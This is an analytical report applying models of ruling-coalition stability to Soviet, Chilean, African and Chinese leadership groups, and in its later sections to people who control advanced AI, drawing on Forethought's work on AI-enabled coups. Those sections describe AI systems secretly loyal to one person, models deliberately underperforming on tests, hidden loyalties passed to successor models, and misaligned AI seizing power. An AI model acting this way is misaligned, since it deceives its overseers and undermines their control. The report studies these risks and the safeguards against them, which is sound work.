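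Beria's fall fits the theory best. He controlled the police and looked like the strongest man left, and within four months of Stalin's death his colleagues combined against him, with help from army officers. The example also predicts that the coalition that removed him would last, but it didn't. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev expelled him, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich from the leadership. None of the three was executed, so by then a leader could lose a power struggle and live.

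Acemoglu and colleagues chose the power numbers to illustrate the episodes and did not measure them. Their account works only if the numbers fall within a narrow range, and no historian could measure power that precisely. With the other numbers fixed, Stalin's must lie between 19 and 22. Above 22 he could remove the rest at once, and just below 19 the group would purge its weakest member. If Stalin has 20, Beria must have between 8 and 11 (own arithmetic).

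### Factions under a leader

In the theory, a "person" can be a faction, and the predicted effect of Zhdanov's death depends on whether the members are individuals or factions. His death should have endangered everyone except Stalin if the members were individuals, but mainly his own clients, who had lost their patron, if they were factions. The victims of 1950 were largely Zhdanov's associates from Leningrad, while the rival group around Malenkov and Beria gained. Treating the members as factions therefore explains the choice of victims better than the example with five individuals does.

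Rival factions can also last when none of them wins. Egorov and Sonin report Newson and Trebbi's (2018) argument that it is misleading to call many nondemocratic regimes "winner-take-all", because factions that cannot defeat one another typically share power.

Stalin's last decade looks like this kind of balance, except that he seems to have arranged it himself. He demoted Malenkov in 1946 while Zhdanov was rising, then brought him back in 1948. After the Leningrad purge he called Khrushchev to Moscow, which gave Malenkov and Beria a new rival. In October 1952 he replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25 people, and he attacked Molotov and Mikoyan, who both outlived him, in front of the party's leaders.

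Acemoglu and colleagues credit their survival to the other leaders, who didn't want the killing to start again. That would be the mechanism the theory describes, but Stalin also died less than five months after the attack, so we can't tell from this case whether his colleagues would have held out for another year.

The more basic disagreement is about whether Stalin needed anybody's consent. Getty (2005), in *Stalin as Prime Minister*, writes that in the 1930s Stalin centralised decisions to an extreme degree and the Politburo fell into disuse. A model in which members vote on one another's removal doesn't fit such a committee very well. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, treats Stalin after the purges as an established autocrat whose allies could no longer credibly threaten him. In the terms of the example, his number would then be above 22. The quiet years after 1939 would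 reflect his choice, and he would have kept Molotov and the others because they were useful.

The two readings differ on whether Stalin's colleagues could have removed him if they had agreed to. I find Svolik's more convincing for the years after 1938, since nobody is known to have come close to trying. But the example also predicts that there would be no attempt, because 10 would have refused to join it.

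### How autocrats lose power

Svolik's figure of 205 rulers out of 303 covers a narrower group of rulers than Egorov and Sonin's summary suggests. It includes only authoritarian leaders who held office for at least one day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. That excludes leaders who died naturally, lost an election or a vote by a ruling body, or handed power to an heir. Svolik could establish how 303 of the 316 leaders who met these criteria fell.

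| How the leader fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Removal by insiders remains the largest category even excluding leaders who lasted less than a year. Svolik calls all 205 cases coups, using the word for any forced removal by someone inside the regime, whether or not soldiers took part.

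Gehlbach and colleagues also report his finding that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships in those years broke official rules or established conventions. If these are roughly the same cases as his nonconstitutional exits, insiders forced out the leader in about 45% of all changes (own arithmetic). That is still a large share, and it supports Tullock's view that dictators should fear their colleagues more than the public.

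The count of leaders' fates provides much less evidence about self-enforcing coalitions than about leaders, because the theory is about whole groups, including the colleagues who lose their places and the leader who keeps his. The count also can't include plots that failed because nobody would join, since outsiders can't distinguish a council where one member refused to join another's plot from one where nobody proposed a plot.

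A better test would use events that nobody in the group chose, such as deaths from natural causes. One could compare the rate of purges in ruling councils in the year after such a death with the rate in similar councils where nobody died. Under the theory, purges should be more common after a death, because some deaths make a stable group unstable. The sample could include Politburo members, but it would have to count every such death, including Kalinin's.

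The fall of the leader could be used in the same way. If the plotters are patient, they should choose a coalition that lasts, and most of them should still be in office some years later. If they are impatient, further purges should follow quickly. Khrushchev's colleagues of 1953 fit the second pattern, although the purge came four years later.

### Whether juntas shrink to one man

Tullock wrote in *Autocracy*, "Empirically the Junta characteristically shrinks to one man." Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a group of military or civilian leaders, rather than a single ruler, governs most nondemocracies. They give no count, so their claim, like Tullock's, is a general impression.

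Data on institutions help test the theory only indirectly. Boix and Svolik find that throughout 1950–1990, between 80% and 90% of dictatorships had at least one political party. Even those without a party or legislature often had a ruling council or politburo. But Stalin had a Politburo too, so the existence of such a committee doesn't show that its members share power.

Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare but to appear in every kind of dictatorship, because a leader has to get away with several grabs for power in a row before he becomes too powerful for his colleagues to remove.

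Historical groups of three can support either the theory or Tullock's story. In Rome, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus cooperated until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. This fits the theory, in which a pair breaks up once it has lost its third member. The next triumvirate is closer to Tullock's story. Octavian pushed out Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC, and then fought Mark Antony for sole power.

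The commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police took power together as a junta in 1973. In 1978, the army commander, Augusto Pinochet, and the other two members removed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, but another air force general took his seat. The junta still had four members when military rule ended in 1990, although Pinochet had long dominated it.

In the basic model, a purge removes the victim's power from the game. In Chile, by contrast, the air force kept its planes and its seat on the ruling council when its commander was purged. An institution with its own weapons may therefore be more secure than the person who represents it, which helps explain how a council can stay the same size while its members change.

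Anyone counting juntas would have to decide whether the members are armed services or individuals. Chile's junta would be stable if its members are the services, but not if they are individuals, because one was purged after five years. The count would also need to include juntas that a rival coup ended early, because these never had time to shrink or to prove stable.

The same problem affects the prediction by Acemoglu and colleagues that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. A simple count would probably match the prediction, but for a different reason. Many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and each wants a seat on the junta. The three commanders who took power in Argentina in 1976 represented those three services, as did the ministers who briefly ruled Brazil in 1969.

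A more useful count would compare juntas in countries with two armed services to those in countries with three. The theory implies that two-member juntas should usually break up sooner.

### Sharing posts in African cabinets

Cabinets offer better data because governments publish who holds each post. *How Is Power Shared In Africa?* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2013) records the ethnic group of each cabinet minister since independence and compares each group's share of posts with its share of the population. The data cover 15 countries from 1960 to 2004, according to Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive but that's never stopped coups*.

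Francois and colleagues find that ruling coalitions in Africa are surprisingly large and that ethnic groups receive posts roughly in proportion to their population. The result also holds for the most powerful ministries alone, so leaders aren't just handing out minor titles. This contrasts with a common picture of African politics, in which one narrow group takes everything until a coup replaces it with another.

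Francois and colleagues find that the ruling group gets substantially more than its share, but that this excess is no different from the bonus the party forming a government normally receives in parliamentary democracies.

The evidence on the theory of ruling coalitions is mixed. Large coalitions count against Riker's minimum winning coalition, while roughly proportional sharing fits what Acemoglu and colleagues assume about shares. But if population stands for power, their model would often exclude a large group entirely. Suppose four ethnic groups make up 41%, 25%, 19% and 15% of the population. Under majority rule, the three smaller groups form the smallest coalition by population that is both winning and self-enforcing, so they should exclude the largest group (own arithmetic). Proportional sharing would give that group about 41% of the posts.

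Population may be a poor measure of power, since a small group can dominate the officer corps. A more serious challenge to the theory is the explanation Francois and colleagues prefer, that leaders include other groups because outsiders might start a revolution and insiders might stage a coup. Unlike a purged member in the basic model, an excluded ethnic group still has people, money and perhaps weapons.

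The fear of coups is closer to the theory's mechanism, but the data can't show that ministers refuse to purge one another because they expect to be next. A stable ethnic balance also doesn't mean that individual ministers are safe. A president can replace a minister with another from the same group, as the Chilean junta did with its air force member, without changing the ethnic shares.

### China's Central Military Commission

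China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members when the Communist Party chose it in October 2022 and two members four years later. World Journal's *軍委高層接連落馬 副主席張升民籲全軍效忠習近平* names the five who fell from power.

| Member in 2022 | What happened to him |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia, vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September |
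| He Weidong, vice chairman | Expelled from the party in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Lost his seat in October 2023, suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Lost his seat in June 2025 |
| Liu Zhenli | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Vice chairman since October 2025, in the Politburo since October 2026 |

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. According to LB.ua's *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026), he had known Xi since childhood, their fathers had fought side by side in the 1940s, and observers considered him Xi's closest ally in the military. The official charges in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) are that he and Liu Zhenli formed self-serving cliques, were disloyal to the party and took huge bribes to help others get promoted.

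The purge went well beyond the commission. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the party disciplined 34 full or alternate members of its Central Committee at the meeting that ended on 29 October 2026, and that 162 of the 205 full members (79%) attended. Neil Thomas, a scholar of Chinese politics, put attendance at 74%, which NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) describes as the lowest since Mao's time. The two figures are consistent if his percentage includes alternate members.

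A shrinking council with one dominant man looks like Tullock's junta. In the elimination model, too, a pair lasts only if its members are equally powerful, and Zhang Shengmin is clearly less powerful than Xi. Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes him as a political officer and disciplinary inspector with little command experience. He led the 2023 Rocket Force investigation, which later spread to the other services. Taken literally, the model implies that he keeps his place only as long as Xi wants him there.

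But the commission differs from a closed group of seven men who each own their power, because its members hold offices that the party leadership can take away and reassign. Xi also draws power from the party, the police and the civilian government, so the coalition that matters is larger than the commission and may be stable even while the commission empties. The party can also refill the empty seats, and it holds its next congress in the second half of 2027.

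The order of events is also inconclusive. If Xi had more than half of the relevant power in 2022, he needed nobody's consent, and the model doesn't explain why he took three years. If he had less, he needed partners for each removal. Zhang Youxia was still vice chairman when Li, Miao and He were removed, so he might have been a partner who was later purged, like A after helping B. He might also have opposed those removals or had no say in them. Without knowing which, one can fit the theory to either case.

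Corruption and disloyalty are also possible reasons, and the official charges may be partly true. We would expect a leader who fears that his subordinates could unite against him to accuse them of forming cliques. But the charge is also convenient against any general who has promoted many others, so it is weak evidence of a plot.

Svolik's book, written before these purges, uses China as an example of regular and institutionalised leadership changes. It argues that formal bodies such as the Politburo Standing Committee reassure a leader's allies, because regular meetings and clear rules make any attempt to grab power easy to see. In 2026, China still followed the formal steps. The Politburo approved the reports on the two generals, and the Central Committee confirmed the personnel changes. The rules made the removals visible but didn't prevent them, and the generals who saw them didn't, or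 couldn't, act together to stop the next one.

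## Applying the theory to groups that control advanced AI

Xi Jinping can remove his generals, but he still needs officers to arrest them and others to command the troops afterwards. Advanced AI might one day do much of that work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Forethought, the AI strategy research institute that published it, expects the danger to come mainly from leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

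They describe three risk factors. AI systems that openly obey a single leader might replace soldiers and officials. Systems that seem to serve an institution might secretly obey someone else. And a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

This analysis concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. In 2025 Forethought described such AI as far beyond anything that existed, and the coups it describes are hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Those incidents fall far short of an army of robots, but hacking is one of the abilities Forethought lists.

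No paper appears to apply the models of ruling coalitions to AI developers, or to states competing over AI. The nearest formal work is *Polarization by Design* (2025), in which two rival elites use AI to shift public opinion. Each expects the other to have the same tools after a change of power, so the one in office has a reason to push opinions to where its rival would find them hard to move. Both elites look ahead, as A does, but the model has no purges. The forecasts about AI in the following pages therefore come from Forethought and the other named works. Fitting them to A, B and C is a new inference that nobody has tested.

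### Whose consent a purge needs

In the trio of A (power 3), B (4) and C (5), A is safe because nobody can purge a colleague without a partner. Those numbers partly represent soldiers, who can refuse orders. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their comrades to do the same, so a president could expect little help from them in a coup. But he thinks current law might allow someone to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

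If machines that obey C replace some of A's and B's followers, C gains as much power as they lose. He would need more than 2 units of new power to outweigh A and B together, but if he takes the power from them, he needs just over 1 unit, giving him 6.1 units to their 5.9. That is about 8% of the group's total power (this report's calculation, as are all later figures in this section without a named source). If he already decides whose orders the new systems follow, he can do this without anyone's vote.

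Forethought adds that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies. This resembles Tullock's shrinking junta, but here the allies lose their places because the leader no longer needs partners. The captains in Myerson's example were expensive and could depose a leader who cheated one of them. Machines would not need such pay or meet in a council that could depose him.

But AI may not be loyal to the person who relies on it. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with misaligned AI systems, whose goals secretly differ from the ones their makers intended. He might rule for a while before the systems took power themselves. In the model, getting rid of A and B would leave him in a pair with the AI, and in a pair the stronger member removes the weaker.

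A coup may also need far less than a majority. Davidson told Filan that a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest believes that the new leader has already won. He drew on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath, so plotters try to make success look certain. Davidson applied the same reasoning to robots, saying that if 10% were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would prevail.

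The model should count only force that will be used. A has 3 units against 9, but could take everything if more than 6 of those 9 stood idle. Designing military AI to refuse unlawful orders weakens the plotter, but designing it to do nothing whenever the law is unclear also weakens everyone who might stop him.

### When one member pulls ahead

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI, for several reasons. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. AI that speeds up AI research could put the first developer to use it far ahead of the others. Governments may also merge projects for security. Inside a project, developers may keep dangerous systems from most of their employees, and once AI does the research, they no longer need to give human researchers access. Chief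 executives and senior officials could still demand access.

Access can narrow in the same way for good reasons. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software weaknesses by itself, to its own staff and selected partners, many of whom were to use it to repair their systems first. This gives defenders a head start, but it also lets one company decide which defenders get one.

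In the four-member group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and D, the fourth member is excluded when D is 10 but rules alone once D passes 12, an increase of little more than 20%.

Only a member's power relative to the others' matters, so nothing changes if AI doubles everyone's power. Suppose one member gains on the others by 5% a month. His power then rises from 10 to 12 in less than four months, and the others have to notice, agree and act before it reaches 12. In the basic model, the others can purge him at once, but real colleagues might spend those months arguing about what his new AI system can do.

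A member whose power grows fast enough can break up any group. Suppose one member's power doubles every year relative to everyone else's, and nobody stops him. If he starts as C in the trio, he outweighs A and B combined after about six months. If he starts as one of ten equal members, he needs a little over three years to outweigh the other nine, and if he starts as one of a hundred, he needs six to seven years. Going from ten members to a hundred roughly doubles the time he needs, and so would halving his growth advantage. Adding members to a council is therefore a weak defence against someone whose power keeps growing faster than everyone else's.

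Colleagues may not stop C in time either. Because A also fears B, A turns against C only when the danger from C is near and likely.

AI can also make the trio more stable by speeding up purges. If B can strike again within weeks instead of years, A gains almost nothing by helping him and has more reason to refuse. Faster and uneven growth makes the trio less stable, and I think this effect is bigger in a group that controls AI, because A's refusal protects the trio only as long as C needs a partner.

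### Power that colleagues can't count

In the basic model, all members know one another's power, but Forethought argues that leaders of an AI project might be able to hide how good their systems are. In April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests. Secretly building up a military force would become easier too, since today it takes so many people and so much time that somebody would notice.

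Hidden power changes who gains from inspection. Suppose A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5. A fourth member who secretly has 10 will lose his place if the others find out, because together they have 12. With 12.1, he would have nothing to fear from discovery. The member with the most reason to resist inspection is therefore strong enough to alarm his colleagues but not yet strong enough to defeat them. If his power grows 5% a month relative to theirs, an annual inspection could easily miss the whole rise from 10 to 12.

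AI also makes disarmament less convincing, because someone who hands over a model can keep a copy, unlike a general who hands over his tanks. Handing over the computer chips that run the model is closer to handing over tanks.

The same difference affects what plotters gain from a purge. Suppose A and B remove C and seize his AI. If they can divide it, as they could with chips, the pillage game applies. They can settle at 6 units each, so A has no reason to refuse. If the AI is a model and both copy all of it, A has 8 units and B has 9. B is still stronger than A, so A still refuses.

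States might face something closer to the pillage game. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that cyber-attacks can give the attacker control of a country's military power, not just disable it. If that is right, an enemy could take over the automated forces a state relied on and use them against it.

### Whether outsiders keep any leverage

People outside a ruling group can matter because the rulers need their work. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power after widespread discontent, because the country couldn't function well without the rest of society's cooperation. He thinks rulers with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Forethought makes the same point about strikes and civil disobedience. It also compares AI to oil, because a government that gets most of its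 revenue from a few AI projects depends less on taxpayers, so its leaders have less reason to keep them prosperous.

In the version of the model where excluded members keep their votes, A and B can rule as a lasting pair because C's votes stop B from purging A. If AI strips outsiders of their remaining power, the group returns to the version where removed members lose everything, and no one outside the pair can protect its weaker member.

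This gives insiders like A a selfish reason to want outsiders to stay strong. B has no such reason, because C's votes hold him back. In a real government, the many people who would be purged next are more like A.

### An AI that enforces the bargain

A junta's members can't make binding promises because nobody above them can enforce those promises, but software might be able to. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the main argument for this. It claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper uses AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

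The argument is that computers can store a detailed goal in many places and correct copying errors, so the goal needn't decay as an oral tradition does. AI workers could then carry it out without the private ambitions that human officials have. To guard against changes in these workers' views over time, the institution could consult a freshly reset copy of the original system, or let many systems with different experiences vote on each hard case. Finally, an institution that dominated the economy and the military could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from growing. On this argument, one goal such a system could preserve is always to do what a particular group of people would have wanted.

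*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible and has little on whether anyone would choose it. Its strongest claim assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and that someone solves the alignment problem (how to give AI the goals one intends). If nobody solves it, misaligned AI might end up ruling instead, according to the paper.

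Such an enforcer could keep A, B and C together for as long as it worked. It could also keep a pair together, such as A and B, and shut C out for good. C would want to sign with A or B first, so the outcome could depend on who reaches the enforcer first.

They might all prefer to sign a three-way agreement before such a race begins. Suppose that each pair is equally likely to sign first and that partners share in proportion to power. On average A would then get 26.8%, B 33.9% and C 39.4%, compared with 25%, 33.3% and 41.7% if all three stay. A and B do slightly better on average from the race, but only if the loser simply gets nothing. If the loser may also face prison or death, even a small additional expected loss makes the three-way agreement better for everyone. Enforcement could therefore preserve a broad group, but it doesn't favour a broad group over a narrow one.

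#### How strong the enforcer has to be

Let the enforcer have power E, take no share, and side with anyone whom the others try to purge. B and C are the most dangerous pair, with 9 between them. The enforcer can protect A from them if

E + 3 > 9, so E must be above 6.

The other two possible victims need less protection, 4 units for B and 2 for C, so an enforcer with more than 6 units of power protects each member from the other two. If it also has less than 12, the three can still switch it off when they all agree, because their combined power is greater. If it has more than 12, they can't, and their agreement is permanent even if they all come to regret it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an arrangement like the first, whose values can change only if certain people decide to change them.

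If the enforcer is secretly loyal to A, then A has 3 + E against 9 and rules alone if E is above 6, which is also the condition for protecting him. The same holds for B when E is above 4 and for C when E is above 2. An enforcer strong enough to protect a member from all his colleagues is always strong enough to let that member rule alone.

Members would therefore have to be sure whom the enforcer serves, and Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that they could be. Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data. Once AI systems build their own successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next with few people involved. But Forethought acknowledges that detection methods will improve too, and in 2025 it described existing examples of deceptive AI as basic and easy to discover. It is too early to know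 whether detection will keep up with concealment.

Doubt can also spoil an agreement that needs no enforcer. In the group with powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10, the member with 6 gives half a unit each to 2 and 3, and the three then safely remove 10. If the gift consists of AI systems that still secretly obey the giver, he really keeps his 6, and he purges the other two once 10 is gone. Let s be the chance of such a trick. The member with 2 has about 9.5% now and would get 22.7% after an honest gift, so he should accept only if

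22.7% × (1 − s) > 9.5%, or s < 58%.

The limit is 55% for the member with 3, who accepts a large risk because they have little to lose. But if being purged is as bad as ruling alone is good, the limit drops to 13% for that member and 11% for the member with 2. Anyone who thinks there is a one in seven chance of a hidden loyalty would then leave the member with 10 in place.

Which side is right about commitment depends on whether outsiders can verify what an AI system will do. If they can, almost any group that reaches agreement could become permanent, including a very bad one. If they can't, a bargain guaranteed by an AI system is no more reliable than the word of whoever built the system. The most worrying case is in between, where one developer understands the systems and everyone else has to trust that developer.

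### What safeguards change

Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and wider sharing of information, access and decisions. Each has some counterpart in the model.

#### Several suppliers

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers, so that one developer's hidden loyalties aren't enough for a coup. How many developers are needed depends on who benefits from the hidden loyalty. Suppose the forces of A, B and C run entirely on AI, the same developers each supply an equal share of every force, and one developer is secretly loyal to one member. That developer's share of the other two members' forces then switches to that member's side.

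| Member with the hidden loyalty | His own power | Power of the other two | Fewest suppliers that stop him from taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7 |

With six suppliers, C gains a sixth of his colleagues' 7 units and has 6.2 against their 5.8. With seven, both sides have 6 and he falls just short. If two suppliers work for him, his colleagues need fourteen. This safeguard therefore requires many more suppliers when one member is already strong, and there may never be even seven independent developers at the frontier. Forethought also warns that having several manufacturers provides no protection if they all use one developer's AI to design their products.

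#### Shared access

Sharing access to advanced AI slows the member who is pulling ahead, and the growth calculation suggests this is more useful than enlarging the council. Forethought proposes sharing general strategic advice widely, releasing hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and never leaving military abilities to a single actor.

Equal access to AI inside a small group can make the group less stable, though. Suppose A, B and C have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and a purge needs more than 55% of the group's power. A and B could remove C, but B would then have 57% of the remaining power and could purge A, so A won't join him and the trio lasts. If equal access gives each member 2 more units, B would have only 54.5% of the power in that pair. A no longer fears him, and together they remove C. Access makes a group safer if people outside it get it too, because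 they can then resist whoever wins.

#### Audits and approvals

An audit can reveal both hidden loyalties and hidden power. Forethought wants independent auditors to see an AI model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. It also wants security measures that bind even the most senior executives. Auditing restores the coalition model's assumption that members know one another's strength, which A's refusal depends on. The auditor must report to people who can act on the result, because a report that only C receives mostly helps C.

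Forethought also suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. If any two of three officials can approve an order and also change the list of officials, two of them can remove the third. They have no reason to hold back, because removal takes two votes and neither could then remove the other. Requiring all three to agree protects each official but lets any one of them block any decision. It would be safer to let two of the three approve orders and to have a separate body, such as a court or legislature, control the list.

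#### Laws that keep outsiders strong

Many of Forethought's proposals aim to keep people outside the leadership able to object. Legislators from all major parties would receive information about new capabilities. Contracts would let companies and governments veto each other's dangerous projects. Employees would keep influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. These measures work like the rule under which removed members keep their votes. They stop a narrow ruling group from shrinking further, but they don't prevent such a group from governing.

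#### Objections

A leader who wants power can try to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help. For example, a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their say in decisions. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder could be enough to stop them.

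The model supports the point about other powerful people under two conditions. Colleagues will defend a safeguard if they see that losing it would let C pass 7 units and if they can act together. They may let it go if each step in weakening it looks small, or if A fears B more than C.

Forethought's last argument is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in preventing it. This applies to the four-member group while D's future is uncertain, but not once D knows that he will reach 12 before anyone can stop him. Agreements to prevent a seizure of power are therefore easier to make early, and a company that has just taken a clear lead is unlikely to sign one.

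Warnings about coups could also make matters worse. A politician who takes them seriously might put his own allies in charge of the AI companies to keep his opponents from doing so first. To his opponents, this would look like the start of a coup. The same spiral occurs when A joins B only because he expects B and C to move against him.

Finally, spreading AI among many developers may raise other risks. Forethought acknowledges that a single national project could reduce reckless competition and better protect AI models against theft, but still advises against centralising unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The coalition model can't settle whether to centralise, because it leaves out accidents and terrorists with stolen AI models.

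### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

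Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies that signed it are to work out auditing standards among themselves, and these standards might later become law.

The government has since added dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by the same day. The commitments are still voluntary, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

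Binding rules may follow. On 4 October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it until 1 February 2027 to report. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering whether to require AI developers to report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter also includes the question of whether to require them to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Democrats in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards.

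The accord does little about the problem of A, B and C. An outside auditor may notice a broken promise, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to its board. The board can punish the chief executive only if he doesn't control it. The commitments also deal mainly with models that behave dangerously, and much less with leaders who might use obedient models against everyone else.

A law could close part of this gap by requiring reports and attaching penalties, but it would matter who receives the reports. The task force answers to the president, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. If incident reports went only to the president, the government could control the companies more easily and would itself be harder to check. Forethought proposes also informing the legislature, including several people from every major party, which would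 leave more people able to object.
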